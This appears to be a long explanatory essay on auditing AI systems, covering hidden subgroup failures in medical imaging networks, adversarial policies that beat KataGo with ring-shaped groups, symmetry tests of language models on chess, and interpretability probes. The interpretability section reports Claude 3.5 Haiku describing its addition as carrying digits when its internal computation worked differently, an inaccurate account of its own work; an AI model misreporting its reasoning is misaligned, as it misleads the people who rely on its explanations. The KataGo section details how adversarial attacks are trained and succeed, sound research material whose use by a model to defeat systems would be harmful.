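To be confident that the error rate on abnormal hips is below 1%, a hospital therefore needs to test the network on about 300 of them without an error, or about 475 if one error occurs. Abnormal hips made up 1.5% of the test images, so finding 300 by random sampling would take 300 ÷ 0.015, or 20,000 X-rays. To put the same limit on missed fractures alone, all 300 abnormal hips would also have to be fractured. Only 14% of the emergency hip images showed a fracture, so random sampling would take about 143,000 X-rays. It is much more practical to search old radiology reports for Paget's disease and deformity and test the network on those patients.

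The researchers' reply to the objection therefore justifies using a small group to raise a suspicion, but not to rule one out. Their other main conclusion, that the network behaved mostly like the human experts, rests partly on the lack of surprises in the planned subgroups, one of which had only nine subtle fractures. An earlier and larger test of the network, with 643 fractures and apparently a different operating point, did find a difference. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports a sensitivity of 98.1% overall but 90.0% for subtle fractures. Subtlety is also the main reason doctors miss fractures on a first X-ray, so the network was weakest on the fractures where help would be most useful.

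Subgroups planned in advance can also fail to show where a system's errors occur. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of hip fractures*, Christensen, Elsoe and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial system on patients at two Danish emergency departments. Among patients who received a definite answer, it caught 186 of 191 fractures and raised 40 false alarms. The researchers divided the results by type of fracture, but one type had only four cases, too few to analyse. Even if the system had caught all four, its true miss rate could have been as high as 53%. Grouping by fracture type also cannot show where the false alarms came from, because those patients had no fracture. If the false alarms had clustered among the 111 patients with metal implants, for example, these groups would not have revealed it.

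### Groups hidden inside a diagnosis

A single diagnosis often covers cases that look quite different and carry different risks. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use *hidden stratification* for such unrecognised groups, which can affect a system's performance in ways its overall score doesn't show. Their main example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. In the test set of a large public chest X-ray collection, 80% of the pneumothorax cases already had a drain.

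A network trained on this collection had an AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The network had probably learned to use the drain as a sign of the disease, which made it best at finding patients whom doctors had already treated. Untreated patients are in much more danger, but they made up only a fifth of the cases, so they had little influence on the overall score.

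The researchers describe three ways to find such groups:

- **Label the likely groups in advance.** This gives clear results, but only for groups that somebody thought of, and labelling takes a great deal of expert time.
- **Read the errors.** This is how a radiologist noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no drain. It can reveal unexpected groups, but a reader may overlook rare or subtle ones.
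- **Let software sort the cases.** A clustering program groups images that produce similar activity inside the network, and a person then examines the groups with the most errors.

For pneumothorax, even a simple clustering program divided the images usefully. Chest drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. On a set of bone X-rays, the same method failed to separate the images with metal hardware, which made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

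### Groups that people have no name for

Hospitals record age, sex and diagnosis because staff find them useful, but a network may group patients differently. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined a system that classifies areas of mammograms as normal or abnormal. Missed abnormalities were not significantly associated with race or breast density, but they were more common where the breast tissue looked distorted, even after the researchers accounted for race, age and density. Auditors who checked only demographic groups could have approved the system without finding this weakness.

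Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, looked for groups without relying on terms radiologists already have, such as the one for distorted tissue. They used a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed records. They trained a network to detect an enlarged heart, then used a program to sort the X-rays into 15 groups based on the network's answers and features from a separate, general-purpose image model. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across groups based on the records, and from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups.

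Part of that wider range is automatic, because the program used the network's own answers to form the groups. In the worst group, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 2%, so the network called nearly every X-ray in it positive. The group's 61% accuracy is therefore roughly the share of those positive answers that were correct. Simply checking the network's positive results could have revealed much the same thing.

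Another, more informative group contained many X-rays with pacemakers, and the network's accuracy on it was 76%. People with pacemakers often have heart disease, so the network may have treated the device as a sign of an enlarged heart. A similar group appeared when the researchers replaced the general image model with a medical one, so the group is less likely to be an artifact of the method. When they retrained the network to do better on this group, the average of its sensitivity and specificity on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the gain could be due to chance.

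The records did not explain some of the groups. Two had almost identical records, but the network caught 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. In another unexplained group it caught 22%, compared with 47% overall. The network may have been responding to something that nobody recorded, or to a combination of features that people have no word for. Bissoto and colleagues recommend that specialists examine images from these groups for a shared feature.

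Other researchers are trying to make the groups easier to interpret. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) combines images with written reports and patient records, so the software can also describe what the cases in a failing group have in common.

Clustering can miss failures too. Training encourages a network to ignore differences that don't help with its task, which *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes as a paradox for programs that cluster the network's internal activity. A fault in how an image was taken might cause errors but leave little trace in that activity.

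A program that searches for groups where a model predicts poorly will nearly always find some, if only by chance, so an auditor should check those groups on new patients. *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026) did this for predictions of death from heart disease. It used a US health survey to identify the kinds of people for whom predictions were strong or weak, then applied the same division to participants in UK Biobank, a large British study. The AUC was 0.761 in the group expected to be strong and 0.708 in the group expected to be weak, a difference too large to put down to chance.

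### The same operating point at another hospital

All the X-rays in the hip fracture comparison came from Adelaide. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also ran the network, unchanged, on 81 hips from Stanford University Medical Center in California. Its AUC there was 0.980, not significantly different from its AUC in Adelaide. But at the operating point of 0.62, sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, so the network missed 10 of the 40 fractures. Specificity was 100%. Forty fractures is a small sample, but chance is not a plausible explanation for the drop, because the 95% intervals for sensitivity don't overlap. The interval is about 59% to 87% for Stanford and 91.8% to 97.9% for Adelaide.

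The researchers concluded that this drop would make the network unusable at Stanford. In an earlier version of their paper, included in a thesis by Oakden-Rayner (2021), *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, they acknowledged that they had no reasonable explanation for the drop. They had expected sensitivity to stay roughly the same if the AUC did.

An invented example shows how the two can separate. At the second hospital, every score is 30% lower.

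| | Scores of fractured hips | Scores of healthy hips | AUC | Fractures scoring above 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Second hospital | 0.67, 0.63, 0.56, 0.49 | 0.21, 0.14, 0.07, 0.04 | 1 | 2 of 4 |

Every fractured hip still scores higher than every healthy hip at the same hospital, so the AUC doesn't change, but two fractures now fall below the operating point. *REDE* (2026), a study of genetic tests for cancer, gives the same explanation for tests that rank patients well in a new group but misclassify many of them. The lower scores explain the numbers at Stanford, but this doesn't explain why the scores fell there. The equipment, the image processing or the patients could all have contributed.

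Other systems have shifted even further. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from one US hospital and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Vietnam. At Stanford, one network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, although its AUC for that condition was still above 0.82. The other network's sensitivity for partial lung collapse rose from 49.5% to 70.0%. A hospital therefore can't assume that one correction will suit every finding.

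As at hospital B, overall accuracy can hide the problem. *Cyst-X* (2025), a study of pancreatic cyst scans, set an operating point using data from six medical centres. At a seventh centre, one of the models had a sensitivity of only 12.5%, but its accuracy was 85.56% because few patients there had the condition it was meant to detect.

A hospital can choose a new operating point. When the hip researchers lowered theirs from 0.62 to 0.0001, sensitivity at Stanford rose to 97.4% and specificity fell to 87.8%. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose and tested the new point on the same 81 images. Such a low value also suggests that the network had scored some real fractures close to zero.

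*Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization* recommends a more careful procedure. The hospital first freezes everything in the system except its operating point. It uses one group of local patients to choose a point that reaches a target sensitivity, then tests that point once on different patients. The second group has to be fairly large. If it contains 40 fractures and the system catches 38, the true sensitivity could still be from 83% to 99%.

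Even an operating point chosen for high sensitivity can be less sensitive at a new site. *MRI-based preoperative WHO grade prediction in meningioma* tested a model that identifies the more aggressive meningiomas, a type of brain tumour. An operating point set to catch 90% of them in the original patients caught 83% elsewhere and correctly classified only 49% of the less aggressive tumours.

### Whether heat maps can warn of errors at a new site

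Changing the operating point does not identify which answers are wrong. Developers often provide heat maps, hoping doctors will notice when a system relies on the wrong part of an image. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 303,768 decisions by each of their two networks. For every decision, they measured how strongly the heat map concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the image, then checked whether this measure helped identify errors beyond what the network's confidence already revealed.

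Adding the heat-map measure to a warning system based on confidence made almost no difference, never raising the system's AUC for detecting errors by more than 0.011. For one network, the relationship between the measure and errors reversed between hospitals. After accounting for confidence, maps that focused more on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the original hospital but fewer in Vietnam. A warning system that had learned the original pattern therefore performed worse in Vietnam.

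Confidence was more useful than the maps for screening out false alarms. In Vietnam, 56.6% of that network's positive findings were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-focused maps reduced it to 50.3%. A map that looked sensible was therefore little guide to whether the finding was right. Chest focus is a crude measure, since a map can fall on the chest and still miss the diseased part, but it resembles the judgement a busy doctor might make at a glance.

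### Acting on what an audit finds

Developers can retrain a system with more examples from a group on which it performs poorly, or change its operating point. Hospitals usually can't retrain it, but they can add human checks, exclude some patients or stop using it. In the hip fracture audit, Liu and colleagues recommend monitoring deformed hips further and excluding them from the system's intended use if the weakness is confirmed.

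Excluding a group works only if its members can be identified before anyone relies on the AI. A radiographer can often see that a hip is deformed. If a group has no known shared feature, nobody can pick out its members by eye, but the program that discovered the group can assign new X-rays to it. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending such patients to a specialist even when no one can explain why the network does badly on them. Liu and colleagues warn that exclusions could leave some groups with worse care, for instance if the patients sent elsewhere wait longer.

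A hospital can act on a bad result more easily if it has decided beforehand what counts as one. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* recommends setting a minimum performance for every planned group and not using the system for any group for which it falls short. Only one of the studies it reviewed reported results by group in the recommended way, and none had set a minimum in advance. An audit can go out of date when a hospital changes its scanners or software. The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, recommends checks for systems already in use.

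Even a careful audit can only detect failures that occur in the cases it includes. If a type of failure affects one patient in 10,000, a test of 400 patients has only about a 4% chance of including even one example.

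## Searching for cases that break a strong system

Finding a rare failure by random sampling takes many test inputs. *Adversarial search* looks for failures deliberately, usually with a program that tries an input, measures how close the system came to failing, changes the input and tries again.

A system might fail only when 20 yes-or-no features of a case all take particular values. If all combinations are equally likely, about one random case in a million (2²⁰) will trigger the failure. But if each matching feature slightly lowers the system's confidence in the right answer, a search can change one feature at a time, keep the changes that lower confidence, and reach the failure after at most 20 changes. This advantage disappears if confidence doesn't change until all 20 features match, so a good search needs some measure of how close a case is to failure.

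### The attack on KataGo

The best-known example comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the opponent captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, a free program that David Wu released in 2019, plays Go far better than people do. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. KataGo tries out possible continuations before it chooses a move, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches.

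Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but it could not see the network's weights. The researchers started it against an early, weak version of KataGo, because an attacker that always loses has few near misses to learn from. As its results improved, they moved it on to stronger versions, and then to versions allowed to search more before each move.

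The first attacker exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then blocked such passes and trained a new attacker, which found a flaw in how KataGo evaluates groups of stones.

The new attacker places a small group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones, and then the attacker surrounds the ring from the outside. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but doesn't take them, and the attacker eventually captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

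| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Extra search helps but is not a practical defence, because ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, and it did not produce a good Go player. The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in a normal game. Strength ratings cannot represent a loop like this, as in rock-paper-scissors, because they put all players in a single order. Anyone who chose KataGo's test opponents by strength would have left the attacker out.

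Other Go programs had the same flaw. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both also superhuman. Those rates are low, but the attacker chose every move as if its opponent were KataGo. People adapted better. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional the win. Other players have since beaten several more programs in the same way.

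### Why ring-shaped groups cause trouble

Nobody is entirely sure why networks misjudge these groups, but Wu gives a partial explanation in a March 2026 interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Some eyes are false and will not last. A common rule of thumb is that an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. This works for ordinary groups, whose stones tend to become disconnected at such a point. In a ring, the stones can still be connected through the rest of the ring, so an eye that looks false may be real.

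Rings are very rare in the games that KataGo plays against itself, so its network has had little opportunity to learn the exception and appears to extrapolate from ordinary groups instead. In a comment on the researchers' article *Beyond the Board*, Wu adds that fights around rings come in an enormous number of varieties. The ring can be large or small, its eyes can be big, small or missing, and the group inside can be alive, dead or undecided. He expects any one attacker to find one or two varieties that work and then stop exploring.

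### What the defences achieved

From December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08% of its practice games from positions containing rings, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined whether this defence and two others would also stop newly trained attackers.

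Another defence was a nine-round arms race, in which the researchers repeatedly retrained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo and its rivals used convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points layer by layer, and Wu had suggested that this might make it hard to judge large groups. The researchers therefore trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans when it uses 32,768 visits.

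| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defender | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 version) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 version) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| More such positions (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
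| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences made a successful attack harder, but none prevented one. Because the vision transformer also lost, convolutional networks are unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never need to explore such positions. The type of network may still matter somewhat. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a hybrid of the two designs cut the success rate of the ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%, in a test based on 24 games.

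In the gift attack, which doesn't involve a ring, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. Wu found that the network's predictions for these positions stayed the same whichever version of the rule was in force. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised, because in real games the rule almost never matters and the same shape is usually harmless. If so, the shape is a shortcut, like the scanner type at hospital A.

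According to Wu, by March 2026 KataGo correctly evaluated the vast majority of the ring positions it had once got wrong, but the underlying problem was "still unsolved". Adding examples by hand works for most positions, but some unusual combinations still defeat the network. KataGo has since adopted transformer networks, released in summer 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. That improves ordinary analysis, but it would take a new search to learn whether the ring attack still works, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built was vulnerable too.

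### Why expert review had not found the flaw

Once a ring is on the board, human players can easily see KataGo's blunder, and novices can easily learn how to save the ring, so a human-style check of one of these games would catch the mistake immediately. But professionals and enthusiasts had practised against KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before them.

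The experts were reviewing normal games, where such rings rarely occur and they were right to trust KataGo's moves. Checking the positions where KataGo was unsure would not have helped either, because its estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% while it was losing.

Expert reviewers may also conclude too much from a few good answers. Wu points out that people can usually grasp the idea of a ring from a handful of examples, while a network seems to need a great many. A teacher who watches a student save three different rings can reasonably conclude that the student understands them, but the same evidence would be much weaker for KataGo. In the arms race, the final version of KataGo beat all eight earlier attackers but lost 42% of its games to the ninth, whose rings look only subtly different to people and are no harder for them to handle.

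Experts were therefore good at recognising this failure but had no practical way to find it. The search could find it without them because the rules of Go determine who has won. Most fields have no comparable rules for determining whether a system's answer is right. A program could generate a million altered chest X-rays in search of a misdiagnosis, but a radiologist might have to decide what each one shows.

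### Tests that need no expert

A *symmetry test* avoids this problem by changing a case so that the right answer should stay the same or change in a known way. If the system's two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which. For example, turning a photograph of a mole upside down does not affect whether the mole is cancerous. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance should give a 30% chance to the event not happening. At hospital A, scanning the same patients on both machines would expose the system that relies on scanner type, even before anyone had diagnosed the patients.

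Someone still has to know which changes are harmless. A mirrored chest X-ray, for instance, is not equivalent to the original because it shows the heart on the wrong side.

Chess has several exact symmetries. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used them to test six language models' evaluations of chess positions. The models scored each position in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn, so a score of +100 means White is about one pawn ahead. The researchers counted two scores as consistent if they were within 300 centipawns of each other, roughly the value of a knight or bishop.

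In their hardest test, the researchers rotated the board by 180 degrees. Pawns are the only pieces that move in a fixed direction, so a position without pawns is worth the same after the rotation, provided that neither side can still castle (a special move of king and rook). About 45% of the original positions allowed castling. To limit its effect, the researchers kept only pairs that the chess engine Stockfish scored within 80 centipawns of each other. In other tests, they mirrored positions from left to right, swapped the two colours, or described positions in words instead of chess notation. Each test used 500 pairs.

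| Change to the position | Consistent pairs, worst model | Consistent pairs, best model |
|---|---|---|
| Turn by 180 degrees | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| Mirror left to right | 27.2% | 76.0% |
| Swap the colours | 32.2% | 77.4% |
| Describe in words | 54.2% | 97.4% |

No model gave consistent scores to more than 10.6% of the rotated pairs. The rest include pairs with scores more than 300 centipawns apart and pairs for which a model gave no score or claimed a forced checkmate. Averages would have hidden many of these cases. GPT-5.1 had the largest average gap, 2,531 centipawns, but gave ordinary scores to both positions in 366 of the 500 pairs. DeepSeek Chat's average of 997 looks better only because it covers just 32 pairs.

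Many of the failures seem to come from misreading the notation rather than misjudging the chess. The models declined to score rotated positions 1,367 times, and in 1,324 of those they wrongly described a legal position as illegal or impossible. They often reported a second king that was not there. They declined only 355 times on the same positions before rotation. Chess notation normally lists Black's home rows first, so the models may depend on pieces appearing in their usual places in the text.

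The results are weaker evidence of how well language models can judge chess when they reason step by step. Five of the six models answered without such reasoning, and the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was consistent on only 3.6% of rotated pairs. The researchers asked about each position once, so some of the disagreement could be random variation. They also created the rotated positions by playing random moves and removing the pawns, so the positions are unlike those in a normal game.

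In one pair, the colour swap exposed an error that a test of accuracy on the original position alone would have missed. Stockfish scored that position at −447, a large advantage for Black, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave −450. With the colours exchanged, White had the advantage and Stockfish's score was +425, but Claude again gave −450. DeepSeek Chat gave −150 and then +150, which is consistent, but both scores far understate the advantage. A system can therefore pass a symmetry test and still be wrong, and one that scored every position as zero would pass all of these tests.

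Strong chess engines can violate symmetries too. Hu and colleagues describe an earlier study of more than 40,000 positions in which Stockfish, searching only a few moves ahead, sometimes scored equivalent positions differently. A later team repeated the tests with deeper searches and positions from real games, and found Stockfish much more consistent.

### Whether rare failures matter

That last finding supports the objection that both kinds of test rely on unrealistic positions. Nobody plays chess from randomly generated positions without pawns, and rings hardly ever appear in Go. The objection is largely right for someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games. The ring flaw existed for years without noticeably harming such users, and rejecting KataGo because of it would have deprived them of an excellent teaching tool.

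The objection holds only if cases keep arriving in the same proportions as before and each failure does little enough harm to tolerate. A failure that affects one X-ray in 10,000 is rare, but a hospital that takes 50,000 X-rays a year would see about five, which is too many if each could kill a patient.

A rare failure can become common when someone who benefits from it chooses the inputs. Before the attack, a KataGo bot could play for years without encountering a dangerous ring, but it encounters one in nearly every game against a player who knows the method. The attacker needs little access to the system, because a person can learn the method from published games and use it against a program whose network is secret. Loan applicants may exploit a lender's model in a similar way if they learn which answers raise their scores. Patients rarely have a reason to fool the system that reads their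 X-rays, although a clinic that earns more from certain diagnoses might.

Rare cases can also become common without anyone intending it. At hospital A, only 25 patients in 1,000 are ill and have a fixed scan, the combination that the scanner rule misses. If hospital B uses only fixed scanners, 500 patients in 1,000 do. The failure would have seemed minor to anyone who found it at hospital A, but finding it would have let them predict the much larger failure at hospital B.

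A strong system can also fail when no opponent is trying to trick it, because users may bring unusual cases themselves. Players have argued for centuries about a famous Go problem from the early 1700s, in which a huge group looks ready for capture but the opponent cannot safely take it. Wu says that a program trained only on normal play is "basically hopeless" at this problem because it badly misjudges the group. He had to train KataGo specifically on that position, and interesting new moves began to appear about halfway through the first week. Anyone who had used the ordinary version to analyze the problem would have received a bad answer from the strongest free program available.

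### What a failed search can show

A failure found by a search is certain, and anyone can replay it, but a search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. The rule of three, which gives an upper bound on the plausible error rate after a run of correct answers, does not apply because the search did not sample its cases at random from those the system will handle in use.

The first defence of KataGo shows how misleading a failed attack can be. The original attacker won none of its 50 games against a version from May 2023, even though that version used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker about 50% more, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version, even with KataGo using 4,096 visits per move. The earlier result had shown only that KataGo could resist one fixed opponent. Tseng and colleagues found that this kind of protection is easy to achieve,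 so repeating known attacks is a weak test.

A successful search can also mislead if it stops too soon. The first attacker that Wang and colleagues trained found the passing trick, which won almost every game, so its training did not push it toward other attacks. They found the ring flaw only after they blocked the trick and searched again.

When a search finds no failures, a reviewer needs to know how much computing it used, what access it had to the system, and whether it could adapt to the system's defences. Tseng and colleagues report the computing for each attack as a share of what the defended system needed. One new attacker used less than 5% as much computing as the version of KataGo from the arms race, and won 81% of games against it when KataGo used 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, the attacker's win rate levelled off at 4%, and someone who had run only that search might have concluded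 that KataGo was nearly safe with more visits. But the ninth attacker from the arms race, which used 26%, won 42% of games against the same version at 65,536 visits.

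## Examining the computation inside the model

The checks described so far infer a system's strategy from its inputs and outputs. *Interpretability*, the study of the computations inside a trained model, is a more direct way to identify that strategy. Before the system makes an error, an engineer at hospital A might find that part of the network responds to portable scanners.

A neural network passes a case through a series of *layers*. Each layer turns one long list of numbers into another, and the final list gives the answer. Anyone with access to the network can record these numbers, which make up its internal activity. Making sense of them is harder, because a single number rarely stands for anything a person would recognise. Researchers mainly use four tools to interpret them.

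| Tool | How it works | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Colours the parts of an input that seem to have affected the answer most | Where the evidence may be |
| Probe | Trains a simple classifier to read a concept from the internal activity | Whether the information is there |
| Reading a middle layer | Sends a middle layer's activity straight to the output stage | What the network would answer if it stopped there |
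| Intervention | Changes the internal activity and reruns the case | Whether the answer depends on that activity |

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example of an intervention. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. They found the internal activity that represented Texas and replaced it with the activity for California. The model then answered Sacramento, so its answer depended on an intermediate step of identifying the state.

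### How a language model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how the same model adds. Its method, from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), starts by training a *replacement model* to imitate parts of the original. The replacement has 30 million *features*, components that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features affected which others. Because the graph describes an imitation, they tested its main predictions by intervening in Claude itself.

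For 36 + 59, the graph showed two paths running in parallel:

1. **Rough size.** Features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
2. **Last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5.
3. **Combination.** The nearest numbers to 92 that end in 5 are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away. The answer is 95.

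If the paths combine in this way, the strategy works whenever the rough estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 89 would be closer to 85 than to 95, so the model would answer 85, which is 10 too low. A person who forgot to carry the one would also get 85, so a reviewer might wrongly blame the model's error on a carrying mistake.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for that conversation had the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text. It learned to add by a separate process, and nothing required its explanations to match its method.

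The false explanation does little harm here, because anyone can check the sum. But Claude also uses these features where a reader wouldn't expect addition. One of them helped it predict the year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number was 36, and adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

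The team also gave Claude the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache and abnormal liver tests. Asked which other symptom to check for, Claude suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the prompt didn't name it. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude's top suggestion became loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem.

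A doctor reading only Claude's written reasons could not have known that the diagnosis had affected the suggestion. But this was a textbook case that the researchers chose as an illustration. They found that Claude generally applied many rules of thumb at once, some less clinically sound than others. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Human concepts in a chess network

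A probe tests for something narrower than a full graph does, but it is quicker to use. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a chess network with 270 million parameters and 18 layers that plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. They looked for six concepts that chess teachers use, such as the knight outpost, in which a pawn protects a knight deep in enemy territory.

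The researchers took positions that experts had labelled by concept, recorded the network's activity at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15, and trained probes to tell positions with a concept from positions without it. In the early layers, the best probes were right up to 85% of the time. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%. Guessing would score about 50% if the two kinds of position were equally common.

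The team then used Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, so memorised openings are useless. Experts labelled 240 positions from these games, 40 for each concept. The table shows the accuracy of the most successful type of probe after training on ordinary chess.

| Concept | Ordinary chess | Shuffled start |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
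| Advancing the kingside pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the queenside pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

Accuracy fell by between about 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points across the three types of probe that Lomasov and colleagues tried, so their description of the drop as 10–20% is too high. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns, and that its early layers represent chess much as people do while its deep layers become "alien".

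### What a failed probe can mean

Most of these probes were linear, so they could only compute weighted sums of the numbers in a layer. A network can store a concept in a form that no weighted sum will reveal, so a concept may still be present when a linear probe fails to detect it. The "alien" reading rests on the assumption that such a concept has faded.

Suppose a layer has two numbers, each +1 or −1, and a concept is present when they match. The positions with the concept are (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and those without it are (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). Each number averages zero in both groups, and no weighted sum of them ranks positions with the concept above the others any better than chance. But their product is +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent.

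*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a real network. The researchers trained it to identify birds, using a method that removes linearly readable information about the background (land or water) from one layer. A new linear probe at that layer had an AUC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. A more flexible probe scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again two layers later. A linear probe can therefore score close to chance when nearly all the information is still there. The researchers forced this change, so the result doesn't show that the chess network represents its concepts in the same way.

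Lomasov and colleagues also tried a more flexible probe, which read the activity for the whole position instead of just the chosen move. It did worst on every concept. On ordinary chess it scored 12 to 17 points below one of the linear probes, although it could in principle have matched that probe by ignoring the extra activity. Its low scores must be at least partly due to how hard it was to train, and the same problem could affect the other probes in deep layers.

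The concepts may also fade because late layers have to produce a move and may no longer need to represent why it is good. AlphaZero, another chess program, shows a different pattern. Probes found the "bishop pair" (having both bishops) most clearly in its middle to late layers, according to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026).

The results on shuffled positions are ambiguous too. A probe trained on ordinary positions could fail on shuffled ones because the network doesn't represent the concept there, or because it represents the concept differently. The network's play falls to near amateur level in Chess960, which is better evidence of a weakness.

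### What a successful probe can mean

A probe can also be accurate for the wrong reason. Suppose an engineer at hospital A trains a probe to read the scanner type from the system that looks only at lung tissue. That system's answers match the scanner type for about 905 of the 1,000 patients because most ill patients have portable scans. A probe that detected only the system's diagnosis would therefore be about 90% accurate, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that the system had learned to recognise scanners.

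The engineer can avoid this by training and testing the probe on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients from each scanner. If the probe still succeeds, the network carries information about the scanner. But it may not use that information, just as a radiologist can notice the type of scanner and ignore it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) makes the same distinction between information that a network encodes and information that affects its final choice. Telling the two apart requires an intervention, which Lomasov and colleagues did not report.

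### Winning moves that a chess network discards

Even a computation that affects the answer may not decide it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. Jenner and colleagues had found in 2024 that its network represents future moves while choosing the next one, an ability called look-ahead. Cruz later found traces of moves up to the seventh in a sequence, although the distant ones were hard to detect with probes.

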